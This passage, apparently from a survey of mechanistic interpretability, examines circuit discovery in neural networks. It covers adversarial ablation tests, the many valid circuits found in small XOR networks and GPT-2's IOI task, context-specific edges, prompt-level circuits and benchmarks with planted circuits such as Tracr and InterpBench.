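Complete ablation sets both masks to 0 and gives an output of 4, the same as the intact model. If we draw each mask independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the output differs from 4 by 1 on average. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel, because KL divergence is positive for both. We can remove the error only by giving P and N high importance, which puts both causes back into the explanation.

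Random masks work less well when many small contributions cancel. Suppose 50 edges contribute +0.1 each and another 50 contribute −0.1 each. Random masks typically move the output by only about 0.3, because most of the changes average out. An adversarial mask that keeps all the positive edges and ablates all the negative ones moves it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use both kinds of mask, and find the adversarial ones by gradient ascent on the error.

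The same requirement rules out a degenerate explanation that is just a lookup table, with a separate piece for every training example. Each piece reproduces the model's output on its own example, and all the others are declared unimportant there. The output stays correct if the others are all ablated together, but the explanation fails when they can stay partly active, because they then interfere.

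We could test a circuit in the same way, by letting each excluded edge carry any mixture of its current and corrupted activations. Bushnaq and colleagues think it very unlikely that circuits found with learned masks would survive adversarial ablation, though they do not test this. Partial ablation still wouldn't replace the completeness test, because the two find different omissions:

| Test | Omits a cancelling pair (P and N) | Omits a backup (B in the OR gate) |
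|---|---|---|
| Complete ablation of everything outside the circuit | No error | No error |
| Completeness, with knockouts inside the circuit | No error | Error of 1 |
| Adversarial partial ablation outside the circuit | Error of 3 | No error |

In the OR gate, the circuit always keeps A, so the output is 1 however much of B is active.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, about 205 of roughly 10,000 active subcomponents mattered for each token. With random masks, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. The adversarial results were much worse:

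| Steps of adversarial optimisation | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can still change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues expect better training to help, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable. A strong enough adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference from many unused parts of the network, and excluding every such combination would rule out short explanations that are nearly always right. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the ablations someone might realistically perform, on the inputs that person cares about.

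## Does a network have one circuit for a task?

A single OR gate is enough to give a network at least two perfectly faithful circuits for one task. Méloux and colleagues counted all the circuits in small multi-layer perceptrons that compute logic gates, which nobody can do for GPT-2 small.

### Counting every circuit

Their main example is a network that computes the XOR of two inputs, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. Its 18 connections have 262,144 possible subsets, each of which is a candidate circuit. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and called it perfect if it always gave the right answer. They found 85 perfect circuits.

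A circuit shows where a computation happens but not what each part of the circuit does, so they looked for interpretations. An interpretation splits each neuron's activations into 0 and 1 at some threshold and assigns the neuron a logic gate that computes its value from its inputs' values. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

They also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that might implement it. One algorithm for XOR is "A or B, but not both", which has "A or B" as an intermediate value. To test whether a set of neurons represents that value, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from another input. If it does, the network's output should match the algorithm's output when "A or B" is replaced with its value from that same input. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 minimal mappings from neurons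 to intermediate values that passed this test for every pair of inputs. Each algorithm had at least one such mapping.

Wider networks had many more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are too low because in these experiments Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had just one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one mapping.

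Training one network on several gates at once reduced both counts, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce them significantly further. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction because a network with more to do should use its neurons more efficiently. Some of the multiplicity may therefore come from spare capacity, and a large language model could have less of that for any one task.

They also trained a larger network, with 784 inputs, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate all of its circuits, but they could enumerate those in its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid ones. Joining each of these to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

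### How much of the count comes from the criterion?

These numbers are so large partly because the criterion doesn't require a circuit to be minimal. Adding harmless connections to a working circuit gives another circuit that meets the criterion. If six connections can each be included or left out without changing any answer, a single mechanism yields 64 circuits.

A task with two binary inputs is also a weak test. The inputs have only four combinations, so there are 16 possible functions, and a circuit that computed one of them at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of computing XOR. Because each circuit runs on its own, it can pass the test without working the way the full network does, as the pruned circuit for the nonsense pronoun task did. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate with their random weights.

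Changes to training did not solve the problem. Training to a much lower loss made little difference. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

Many of the interpretations are less different than the count suggests. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In this circuit, two neurons in the first hidden layer, R and S, feed a neuron T in the second. Half of the interpretations assign R and S these values:

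| Inputs | R | S | Activation of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | Medium |
| One of each | 1 | 0 | High |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | Low |

With a threshold between medium and high, T is 1 only when the inputs differ, so it computes "R and not S". With a threshold between low and medium, T is 1 exactly when R is 1. This fits both "R" and "R or S", because these gates disagree only when R is 0 and S is 1, which none of the four inputs produces. If we treat gates that agree on all four inputs as the same, the 24 interpretations reduce to six.

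Patching could distinguish "R" from "R or S". We would run the network with both inputs at 0 and overwrite R with its activation from the run with both inputs at 1. R would then be 0 while S was still 1, and T's activation would show which gate is right. A criterion that included such runs would rule out some interpretations, but it would not settle where to put the threshold, because T has three levels and both ways of splitting them are accurate.

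Stricter criteria also make circuits in language models more alike. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) learned edge masks for IOI in GPT-2 small from several random starting points. When they trained the masks only to choose the right name, the circuits shared 35 of the 644 edges that appeared in at least one circuit. When they trained the masks to match the full model's output distribution, the circuits shared 226 of 787. But Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the extra shared edges do general work that has little to do with names.

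The answer can be unique if the target is precise enough. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) set an interchange test and a pass mark for IOI. In each of five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed.

### Neuron groups in pretrained models

Interpretability researchers often report that changing a specific group of neurons changes a model's answer. For example, when the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models because a group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

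The questions took two steps to answer, for example "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz patched 12 selected MLP neurons with their activations from a question about the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

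The whole group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. These cases were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, as measured by the logit difference between the right answer and the intermediate one:

| Logit difference before patching | Cases where separate subsets each changed the answer |
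|---|---|
| Below 4 | 13 of 15 |
| 4 or more | 4 of 13 |

A logit difference of 4 means odds of about 55 to 1. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, and because the confident and unsure cases involve different questions.

Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, although a subset's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If the logit difference starts at 2, any five neurons are enough to change the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it starts at 4, the change takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The neurons have the same effects in both cases, so whether a subset is unique depends on the starting logit difference as well as on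 the network.

These subsets change an answer rather than reproduce it, so they are not circuits in the usual sense. Yavuz intervened only at the last token, and neurons outside the chosen 12 might also have worked. When Yavuz rephrased a question, the subsets kept almost the same ranking by effect, but they had little effect on other questions.

A second experiment shows how a weak test can create alternative circuits. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B about capital cities and set 12 neurons to zero, which lowered the logit difference by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On eight of ten questions, separate subsets of the 12 each produced at least half of the group's effect. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals (resampling) changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The subsets were therefore alternative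 ways of removing a nearly constant signal, and resampling would have ruled them out as explanations of how the model recalls a particular capital.

### When the search is noisy

Two searches can also return different circuits because of sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that a slightly different sample of prompts can push an edge's average effect across the cut-off.

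An edge's measured effect in GPT-2 small varies between prompts. The standard deviation was often about half of the mean with exact patching, and often larger than the mean with EAP's gradient estimates. For 100 prompts, these figures imply a standard error of about 5% of the mean for exact patching and more than 10% for EAP.

They then resampled the prompts 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each sample, using three models and three tasks. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.56, at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The index was about 0.8 when they instead generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones.

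The search settings could matter even more. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits with 10 and 28 edges. The versions differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in which ablation they used. The two circuits shared only three edges, although each gave the same answer as the full model on about four-fifths of the prompts.

This instability doesn't prove that a model has several good circuits. The circuits from resampled prompts gave a different answer from the full model 44% of the time on average, so many of them were poor. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8. They also propose reporting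 a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit.

Such a distribution makes sense for errors that more prompts would reduce, but could mislead for an OR gate. A greedy search that tests edges in random order would keep A half of the time and B the other half, however many prompts it used. Giving each circuit a probability of 50% would suggest that only one of them is right.

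### Rival claims and compatible ones

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe circuit searches as sampling from an "equivalence class" of valid circuits. The phrase recalls Markov equivalence, but the graphs in a Markov equivalence class are incompatible descriptions of the same causal structure. For example, the three graphs that fit the weather records differ in the direction of their arrows, so at most one of them can be true, and an experiment could show which.

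In the OR gate, by contrast, "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" are both true of the same network. The investigator has already tested both claims, so no further experiment could eliminate either. The set of valid circuits shrinks only if someone changes the criterion. The question "Which is the circuit?" therefore has no single answer under the current one.

Some of the multiplicity reflects our ignorance of what the network does. "T computes R" and "T computes R or S" predict different results for the patched run, so at most one is right. This case is much closer to Markov equivalence, because observing the network on ordinary inputs can't distinguish the two hypotheses about the mechanism, but an intervention can. Experiments can also test whether a head is a dormant backup or is active in the normal run.

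Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response to non-uniqueness, which is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the idea that a network has one true decomposition, and argues that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

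A realist would respond that the network performs the task in some particular way, and that an explanation should describe it. On this view, finding 85 perfect circuits means that the criterion is too weak. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough, because a very different explanation might need only one more neuron. They suggest borrowing stricter requirements from the theory of causal abstraction, so that an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify causally anything it leaves out.

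A realist can accept several sufficient circuits, because a single description of the network can imply them all. For the OR gate, that description is "A and B both carry the signal, and either is enough." For a large model, such a description could be much bigger than any one circuit.

The pragmatic answer also depends on the goal. A circuit containing only A predicts the network's output perfectly as long as nobody intervenes, but removing the behaviour requires knowing about B too.

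### What could play the part of a CPDAG?

A CPDAG summarises a Markov equivalence class by showing which arrows all of its members share. The obvious counterpart for circuits is the set of edges that all valid circuits share, but this set leaves out every redundant route. If the behaviour survives the ablation of one edge, the rest of the network is a valid circuit without that edge, so the set can include only edges whose individual removal breaks the behaviour. For the OR gate, the set is empty.

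Chen and colleagues looked for edges shared by IOI circuits that work when all other edges are set to zero. They penalised each new search for reusing edges from earlier circuits. One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Only 11 edges appeared in every circuit in a set of 20 with an average accuracy above 99%.

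With only those 11 edges, the network still chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and with only three of them it did so 86.7% of the time. The three edges form a path from the input through the first MLP to the value projection of head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. This path is a strange candidate for the core of the mechanism, because that head is one of the negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's score.

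In the three-edge circuit, the head's query and key projections receive no input, so the head presumably attends to all tokens equally and lowers each word's score according to how often it has appeared. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would score higher. If this is right, the shared core reaches the right answer by a different method from the full model's.

The core is not essential either. Removing any one of its three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. But when they split the prompts by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits without these edges for each half. The edges shared by all the circuits therefore depend on how broadly one defines the task.

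The undirected edges in a CPDAG also show where the graphs it represents differ. A summary of circuits would likewise need to record which edges can replace one another, such as "A or B". The blocking sets of Hadad and colleagues record this, but finding them all is feasible only in small cases.

Another approach is to decide when two interpretations count as the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This would merge some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues count separately. For example, they found both of these XOR algorithms in the same neurons of one network:

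- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on the intermediate neurons turns one algorithm into the other, so any network that implements one also implements the other. Under the definition, they count as a single interpretation.

Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples:

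1. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged.
2. They check whether a model's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. The comparison ignores differences that a linear transformation can remove.
3. They repeat this in both directions and compute a score called congruity. It is 1 if the variant is closer half of the time, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

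They tested this on transformers with hand-coded algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms used sorting and two used counting. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On IOI, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

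However, the first step requires already having a circuit. If a model has several valid circuits, which components count as "outside the circuit" depends on the one the researchers start from. In the OR gate, researchers who start from the circuit with only A can alter B, and vice versa. The congruity score could therefore depend on an arbitrary choice between equally valid circuits.

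## Does the circuit change with the input?

So far, each circuit has been one subgraph for a whole set of prompts. But a connection can matter on one prompt and have no effect on another. If searches on two sets of prompts return different circuits, the network may work differently on the two sets, or the searches may have found different but equally valid circuits, like the many that exist in small XOR networks.

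### Edges that disappear in some contexts

Suppose the neighbour in the burglary example phones when the alarm rings, but only if he is at home. An ordinary DAG has to include an arrow from the alarm to the call, and it cannot show that the arrow has no effect while he is away.

Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013, first published in 1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, define the missing concept. A context c assigns particular values to some set of variables C. X and Y are contextually independent given Z and c if

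P(X | Y, Z, c) = P(X | Z, c)

whenever Y, Z and c can occur together. Ordinary conditional independence would require this for every value of C.

An edge from Y to X is vacuous in a context if, in that context, the distribution of X is the same for every value of Y. To find the independences that hold in a context, one deletes the vacuous edges and applies d-separation to the remaining graph, with C in the conditioning set. When the neighbour is away, this deletes the edge from the alarm to the call, so burglaries and calls are independent. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every independence found this way holds, and that no method could find more from the graph and the list of vacuous edges alone.

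A labelled DAG records the same information in one graph. Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013), in *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs*, label each edge X → Y with the values of Y's other parents for which Y does not depend on X. In one of their examples, a guard watches people approach a building. Spies always wear badges and visitors never do, while among workers, women wear them more often than men. The edge from gender to badge therefore gets the label {spy, visitor}. The labels reduce the number of probabilities needed from 11 to 9, and the single graph replaces two separate ones, one for workers and one for everyone else.

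In an OR gate, the edge from A has the label B = 1 and the edge from B has the label A = 1. When A and B are both 1, both labels apply, but we can't delete both edges, because each can be deleted only while the other input stays at 1.

### Switches inside a network

A ReLU, a common unit in neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, a − b), where a ranges from 0 to 3. When b is 5, the output is 0 for every value of a, so the edge from a is vacuous. When b is 1, the output depends on a. But if an ablation replaced a with 6, the neuron would output 1 even with b at 5. Whether the edge is vacuous on a given input therefore depends on which replacement values we allow.

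Attention can also nearly remove an edge, depending on the input. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors from different token positions, with weights that depend on a score for each position. If one position's score is 7 below the highest, its weight is at most about 0.001, so the edge through its value vector has almost no effect on that prompt. Changing the position's key could still matter, because it could raise the score and therefore the weight.

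Labelled DAGs don't transfer directly to neural networks, because Pensar and colleagues define them for discrete variables and activations are continuous. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) adds that full labelled graphs are hard to read, and that their labels cover only contexts set by a variable's own parents. In practice, circuit researchers use a threshold to decide which edges count as part of the circuit on each input.

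### One input, all inputs and the average

Let δₑ(x) be the effect of edge e on the model's score for input x, and let t be the threshold. There are then three different graphs one might call the circuit:

- The graph for input x contains every edge with |δₑ(x)| > t.
- The union contains every edge that passes this test on at least one input.
- The average graph contains every edge for which the mean of δₑ(x) over all inputs is above t or below −t.

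Suppose half of the prompts are of type P and half of type Q, and t is 0.5.

| Edge | Effect on P | Effect on Q | Mean effect | Graphs that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | +1 | +1 | +1 | All |
| e₂ | +2 | −2 | 0 | P, Q and the union |
| e₃ | +0.8 | 0 | +0.4 | P and the union |

The average graph omits e₂, which has the largest effect on every prompt. Taking absolute values after averaging doesn't help, because e₂'s mean effect is already zero. Averaging the absolute values would restore e₂ but still omit e₃. The union contains all three edges but overstates what the network uses on Q.

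The usual faithfulness score can also miss the omission of e₂. If the full model's logit difference is 5 on P and 1 on Q, ablating e₂ makes it 3 on both. The average stays at 3, so the circuit gets a perfect normalised score although it is wrong by 2 on every prompt. KL divergence reveals the error, averaging about 0.15 if the model chooses only between two names.

The effects cancel across inputs rather than along paths. This resembles the XOR example, where a cause had opposite effects depending on a second variable. Separating P from Q reveals the cancellation, but a labelled DAG would not, because e₂ is never vacuous and so gets no label.

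### Cancellation across token positions

Scores can also cancel within a single prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) usually sums an edge's scores over all token positions, so an edge that scores +3 at one position and −3 at another gets a total of 0. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ranked the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small in two ways, once by summing absolute scores over positions and once by taking the absolute value of the summed scores. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they applied one ranking method to different subsets of the data.

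Summing also causes the opposite error, because an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Ranking edges by their largest score instead of the sum changed 17.5% of the edges in the top 1%.

Their method scores each edge separately at every position, and also scores the connections between positions through which a head receives keys and values from earlier tokens. When prompts differ in length, the same position may play different roles, so they divide each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another would both be labelled as the subject. A language model can write the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

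Across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits matched the models' answers with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position includes each of its edges at every position. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. If the spans in an IOI prompt are labelled by the roles of the two people, prompts that introduce those roles in a different order need a separate circuit.

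### Circuits for single prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a circuit for each prompt separately. Their method, ACC++, explains why attention heads attend where they do. It needs one forward pass and no second prompt:

1. It starts from the components that directly affect the score of the right answer.
2. For each head that attends strongly from one token to another, it splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. It then splits each output into the directions that affect this head's attention, which come from the singular value decomposition of the head's query–key matrix.
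3. It ranks these pieces by their estimated contribution to the attention weight. It removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. The removed pieces become edges, which the paper calls signals. The method then repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight that uniform attention would give. A lower threshold produces larger graphs, and Franco and colleagues describe their rule for choosing the threshold as a heuristic. The circuits in GPT-2 small have 154 edges on average. They omit what causes an MLP to produce its signal, because the method traces only attention.

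The prompts covered 15 wordings and both orders of the names. The name that appears only once comes first in one order ("Mary and John … John") and second in the other ("John and Mary … John"). Franco and colleagues compared the circuits by the signals they share and grouped similar ones. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two families, one for each order, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller families that followed the wording.

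The two families in GPT-2 small share many components. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover, appears in both but receives very different signals at the same token, a difference that a graph of components alone would not show. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automated procedure labels "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, that signal would point to the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

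The descriptions are less certain than the split. One language model wrote them and another judged them, and in GPT-2 small 63% of the signals passed a test of whether their descriptions fit better than chance. The split could also partly reflect the greedy removal in step 3, because a small change in the prompt could change which of several redundant signals the method removes first.

The same method, applied to IOI in four languages, grouped the circuits of mGPT, a multilingual model, first by name order and then by language. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 between syntactic distance and circuit distance across only six pairs of languages.

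### Where the published IOI circuit fails

A circuit that describes only the average prompt should fail on some individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures by pairing each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts. For each of the million pairs, it ablated everything outside the published circuit and measured the KL divergence between the resulting output and that of the full GPT-2 small.

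The worst pair had a divergence of 14.64, and the worst cases often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are inactive on most prompts but active in these cases. That would be a clear case of context-specific structure, but they did not identify the components.

The circuit also did badly on ordinary prompts. Its mean divergence was 5.15, as large as if the model were certain of a word to which the circuit gave a probability of 0.6%. The way prompts were paired probably explains some of this. Earlier tests changed only the names, but here the corrupted prompt could also have a different object and place. The ablated edges could then carry the wrong object into the run, and a circuit for choosing between names was not meant to supply the right one.

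A large divergence does not necessarily mean that the network has switched mechanisms. In the Greater-Than results, the worst cases paired a starting year such as 94, which allows few answers, with a corrupted year of 01, which allows almost any. The circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten of these cases.

### Rare and common tokens

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the input while keeping the task the same. In their copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, drew all the words in a prompt from one band, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

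The circuits depended only slightly on frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs from different bands. Repeating the search within one band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band. In this model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from a band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other samples.

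Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences matter by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding those unique to one. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the condition the added edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. The transfer efficiency, which is the second gain divided by the first, was 97% in this model and between 81% and 97% in every model tested. Edges that appeared specific to rare words therefore raised accuracy almost as much on common ones.

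The edges common to all five conditions were not enough by themselves, reaching only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Keeping only the edges common to every condition therefore discards edges that most circuits use, as it did for the OR gate.

These results would mean little if the procedure could not detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. They confirmed by ablation that in six of the models the copying rule depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs, and they ran the same analysis on those six.

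| | Frequency bands | Two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index within a condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Jaccard index between conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81–97% | −6% |

The procedure clearly detects two separate mechanisms, but it might miss a subtler difference. The two rules depend on different kinds of component, whereas mechanisms in pretrained models may not be so distinct.

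One result fits less well with a single mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of answers right on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands got 72% right on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Rare words may need more of the same mechanism, which would be a mild form of input dependence. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

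They also copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the prompt that the copy came from at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts were from the same band. But copying worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, so copying it could work even if different mechanisms computed the answer in each band.

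The study doesn't cover differences between token positions either, because ACDC kept or removed each edge at all positions at once. Two bands could use the same edge at different positions and still appear to share a circuit.

### Edges or whole components?

The transfer results depend on keeping only the edges that the search selected, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation. Source-level evaluation is more lenient because it keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them was selected. A circuit with one selected outgoing edge from every component would get a perfect source-level score, since nothing would be ablated.

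For the edges common to all five conditions, source-level accuracy exceeded edge-level accuracy by 22 points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. In a source-level test alone, these edges would have seemed nearly sufficient in the larger model. Such a test can also make two circuits look interchangeable when they share components but need different connections between them.

### Separating real dependence from arbitrary choice

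The table compares three networks on two groups of prompts, P and Q. Each network outputs 1 if at least one of two heads, A or B, is active and connected to the output. The table shows the output with each head alone and the output of the full network without A.

| Active on P | Active on Q | A alone: P, Q | B alone: P, Q | Without A: P, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
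| A | B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A | A and B | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In the first network, either circuit works on both groups, but a search may return A for P and B for Q only because it broke a tie differently. In the second, the circuits differ, and neither works on the other group. In the third, a search may return A for both groups even though Q has an additional route. Ablating A in the full network reveals that route, because the behaviour survives on Q and fails on P.

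A test for input dependence therefore has four steps:

1. Extract several circuits from each group, to measure how much they differ by chance.
2. Run every circuit on both groups, keeping only its selected edges. If the choice was arbitrary, a circuit from P should do as well on Q as Q's own circuits do.
3. If it does worse, check whether it is merely smaller or Q merely harder. Add the edges unique to P to the shared ones, and compare the gain on the two groups.
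4. Ablate each circuit in the full network on both groups, to find routes that are active in only one.

The frequency bands look like the first network on steps 1 to 3, except that performance is weaker on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one family work on the other, so the difference between name orders in IOI is still unresolved.

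There is indirect evidence that a circuit for one name order might not work on the other. Chen and colleagues looked for IOI circuits without the three edges that their other circuits shared, and found accurate ones for each name order but none for all the prompts. If a circuit for one order had also worked well on the other, it would have been a circuit for the whole task. Either none of those circuits transferred, or the search on the full set of prompts missed the ones that did.

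## How well do the methods recover a circuit known in advance?

A search can miss circuits that exist, as may have happened when Chen and colleagues looked for IOI circuits without the three shared edges. To measure how often a method misses edges or adds false ones, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know.

Some papers test methods against circuits that people found by hand. *S³martCirc* (2026), for example, treats the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues as ground truth and reports what share of it each method recovers. But that circuit is itself a hypothesis. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) replaced the activation of each component in GPT-2 small with its value on another prompt and counted how often the answer changed. Replacing a component in the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components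 outside it, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside. These averages exclude the first MLP, which changed the answer 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not study that MLP, so a method that included it would be penalized.

### Compiling a circuit or training one in

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program determines which component carries out each step, so the algorithm is known by construction. Unlike trained models, the compiled models have weights and activations that are mostly zero, and they use only a small part of their capacity.

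InterpBench tries to keep the known circuit but make the network more realistic. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues assign each component of the known circuit to a component of a new transformer, then train the transformer with three penalties:

1. They replace an assigned component's activation with its value on a second input, and make the same replacement in the known algorithm. The penalty applies if the outputs differ.
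2. They do the same to a component outside the circuit. The penalty applies if the output changes at all.
3. They run the model without intervening and penalise wrong answers.

They added the second penalty to an earlier method. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2 and one component computes all of it, while a second adds x to the output and a third subtracts x. The extra contributions cancel, so this network would pass the first and third tests, but it would fail the second because swapping either extra component alone changes the output.

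Gupta and colleagues report that InterpBench models resemble ordinarily trained models more than compiled models do. They ran ACDC at many thresholds and measured each model's accuracy after removing the parts ACDC had rejected. Across five tasks, the accuracies of ordinarily trained models correlated at 0.80 with those of InterpBench models and at 0.57 with those of compiled models.

### Is the planted circuit the only valid one?

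A transformer compiled from a known program can have more than one correct circuit. The transformer that computes the proportion of "x" characters had two, depending on whether the ablation destroyed information about position. InterpBench includes the same task.

The results for the trained models also depend on the type of ablation. Swapping the activations of single components outside the planted circuits had almost no effect on the output, and mean ablation had little effect either. Zero-ablating a single outside component often changed the output, and for some components in one model it changed every output. Outside components may supply constants that the rest of the network needs, because training on swaps does not penalise this.

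The usual test of a circuit's faithfulness is to mean-ablate everything outside it at once, and many planted circuits do poorly on this test. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks. On the two tasks with numerical outputs, it was 0% and 53%, though the 0% rose to 84% when Gupta and colleagues accepted errors up to 0.25 instead of 0.05. Adding edges that the benchmark counts as false could therefore improve a circuit's faithfulness under mean ablation, and a method that searches for high faithfulness could include them for that reason.

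Swapping outside components one at a time can also miss components that matter only in combination. For 69 models added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside components together to make such backups less likely.

Some planted circuits also contain unnecessary components. In a task that copies its input, at least one planted component had no measurable effect when swapped, but the benchmark still counts leaving it out as an error. The training constrains whole heads but not their queries, keys and values, so the benchmark can't determine which of these a head should use. Gupta and colleagues merge the three before scoring.

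### Scoring a recovered circuit

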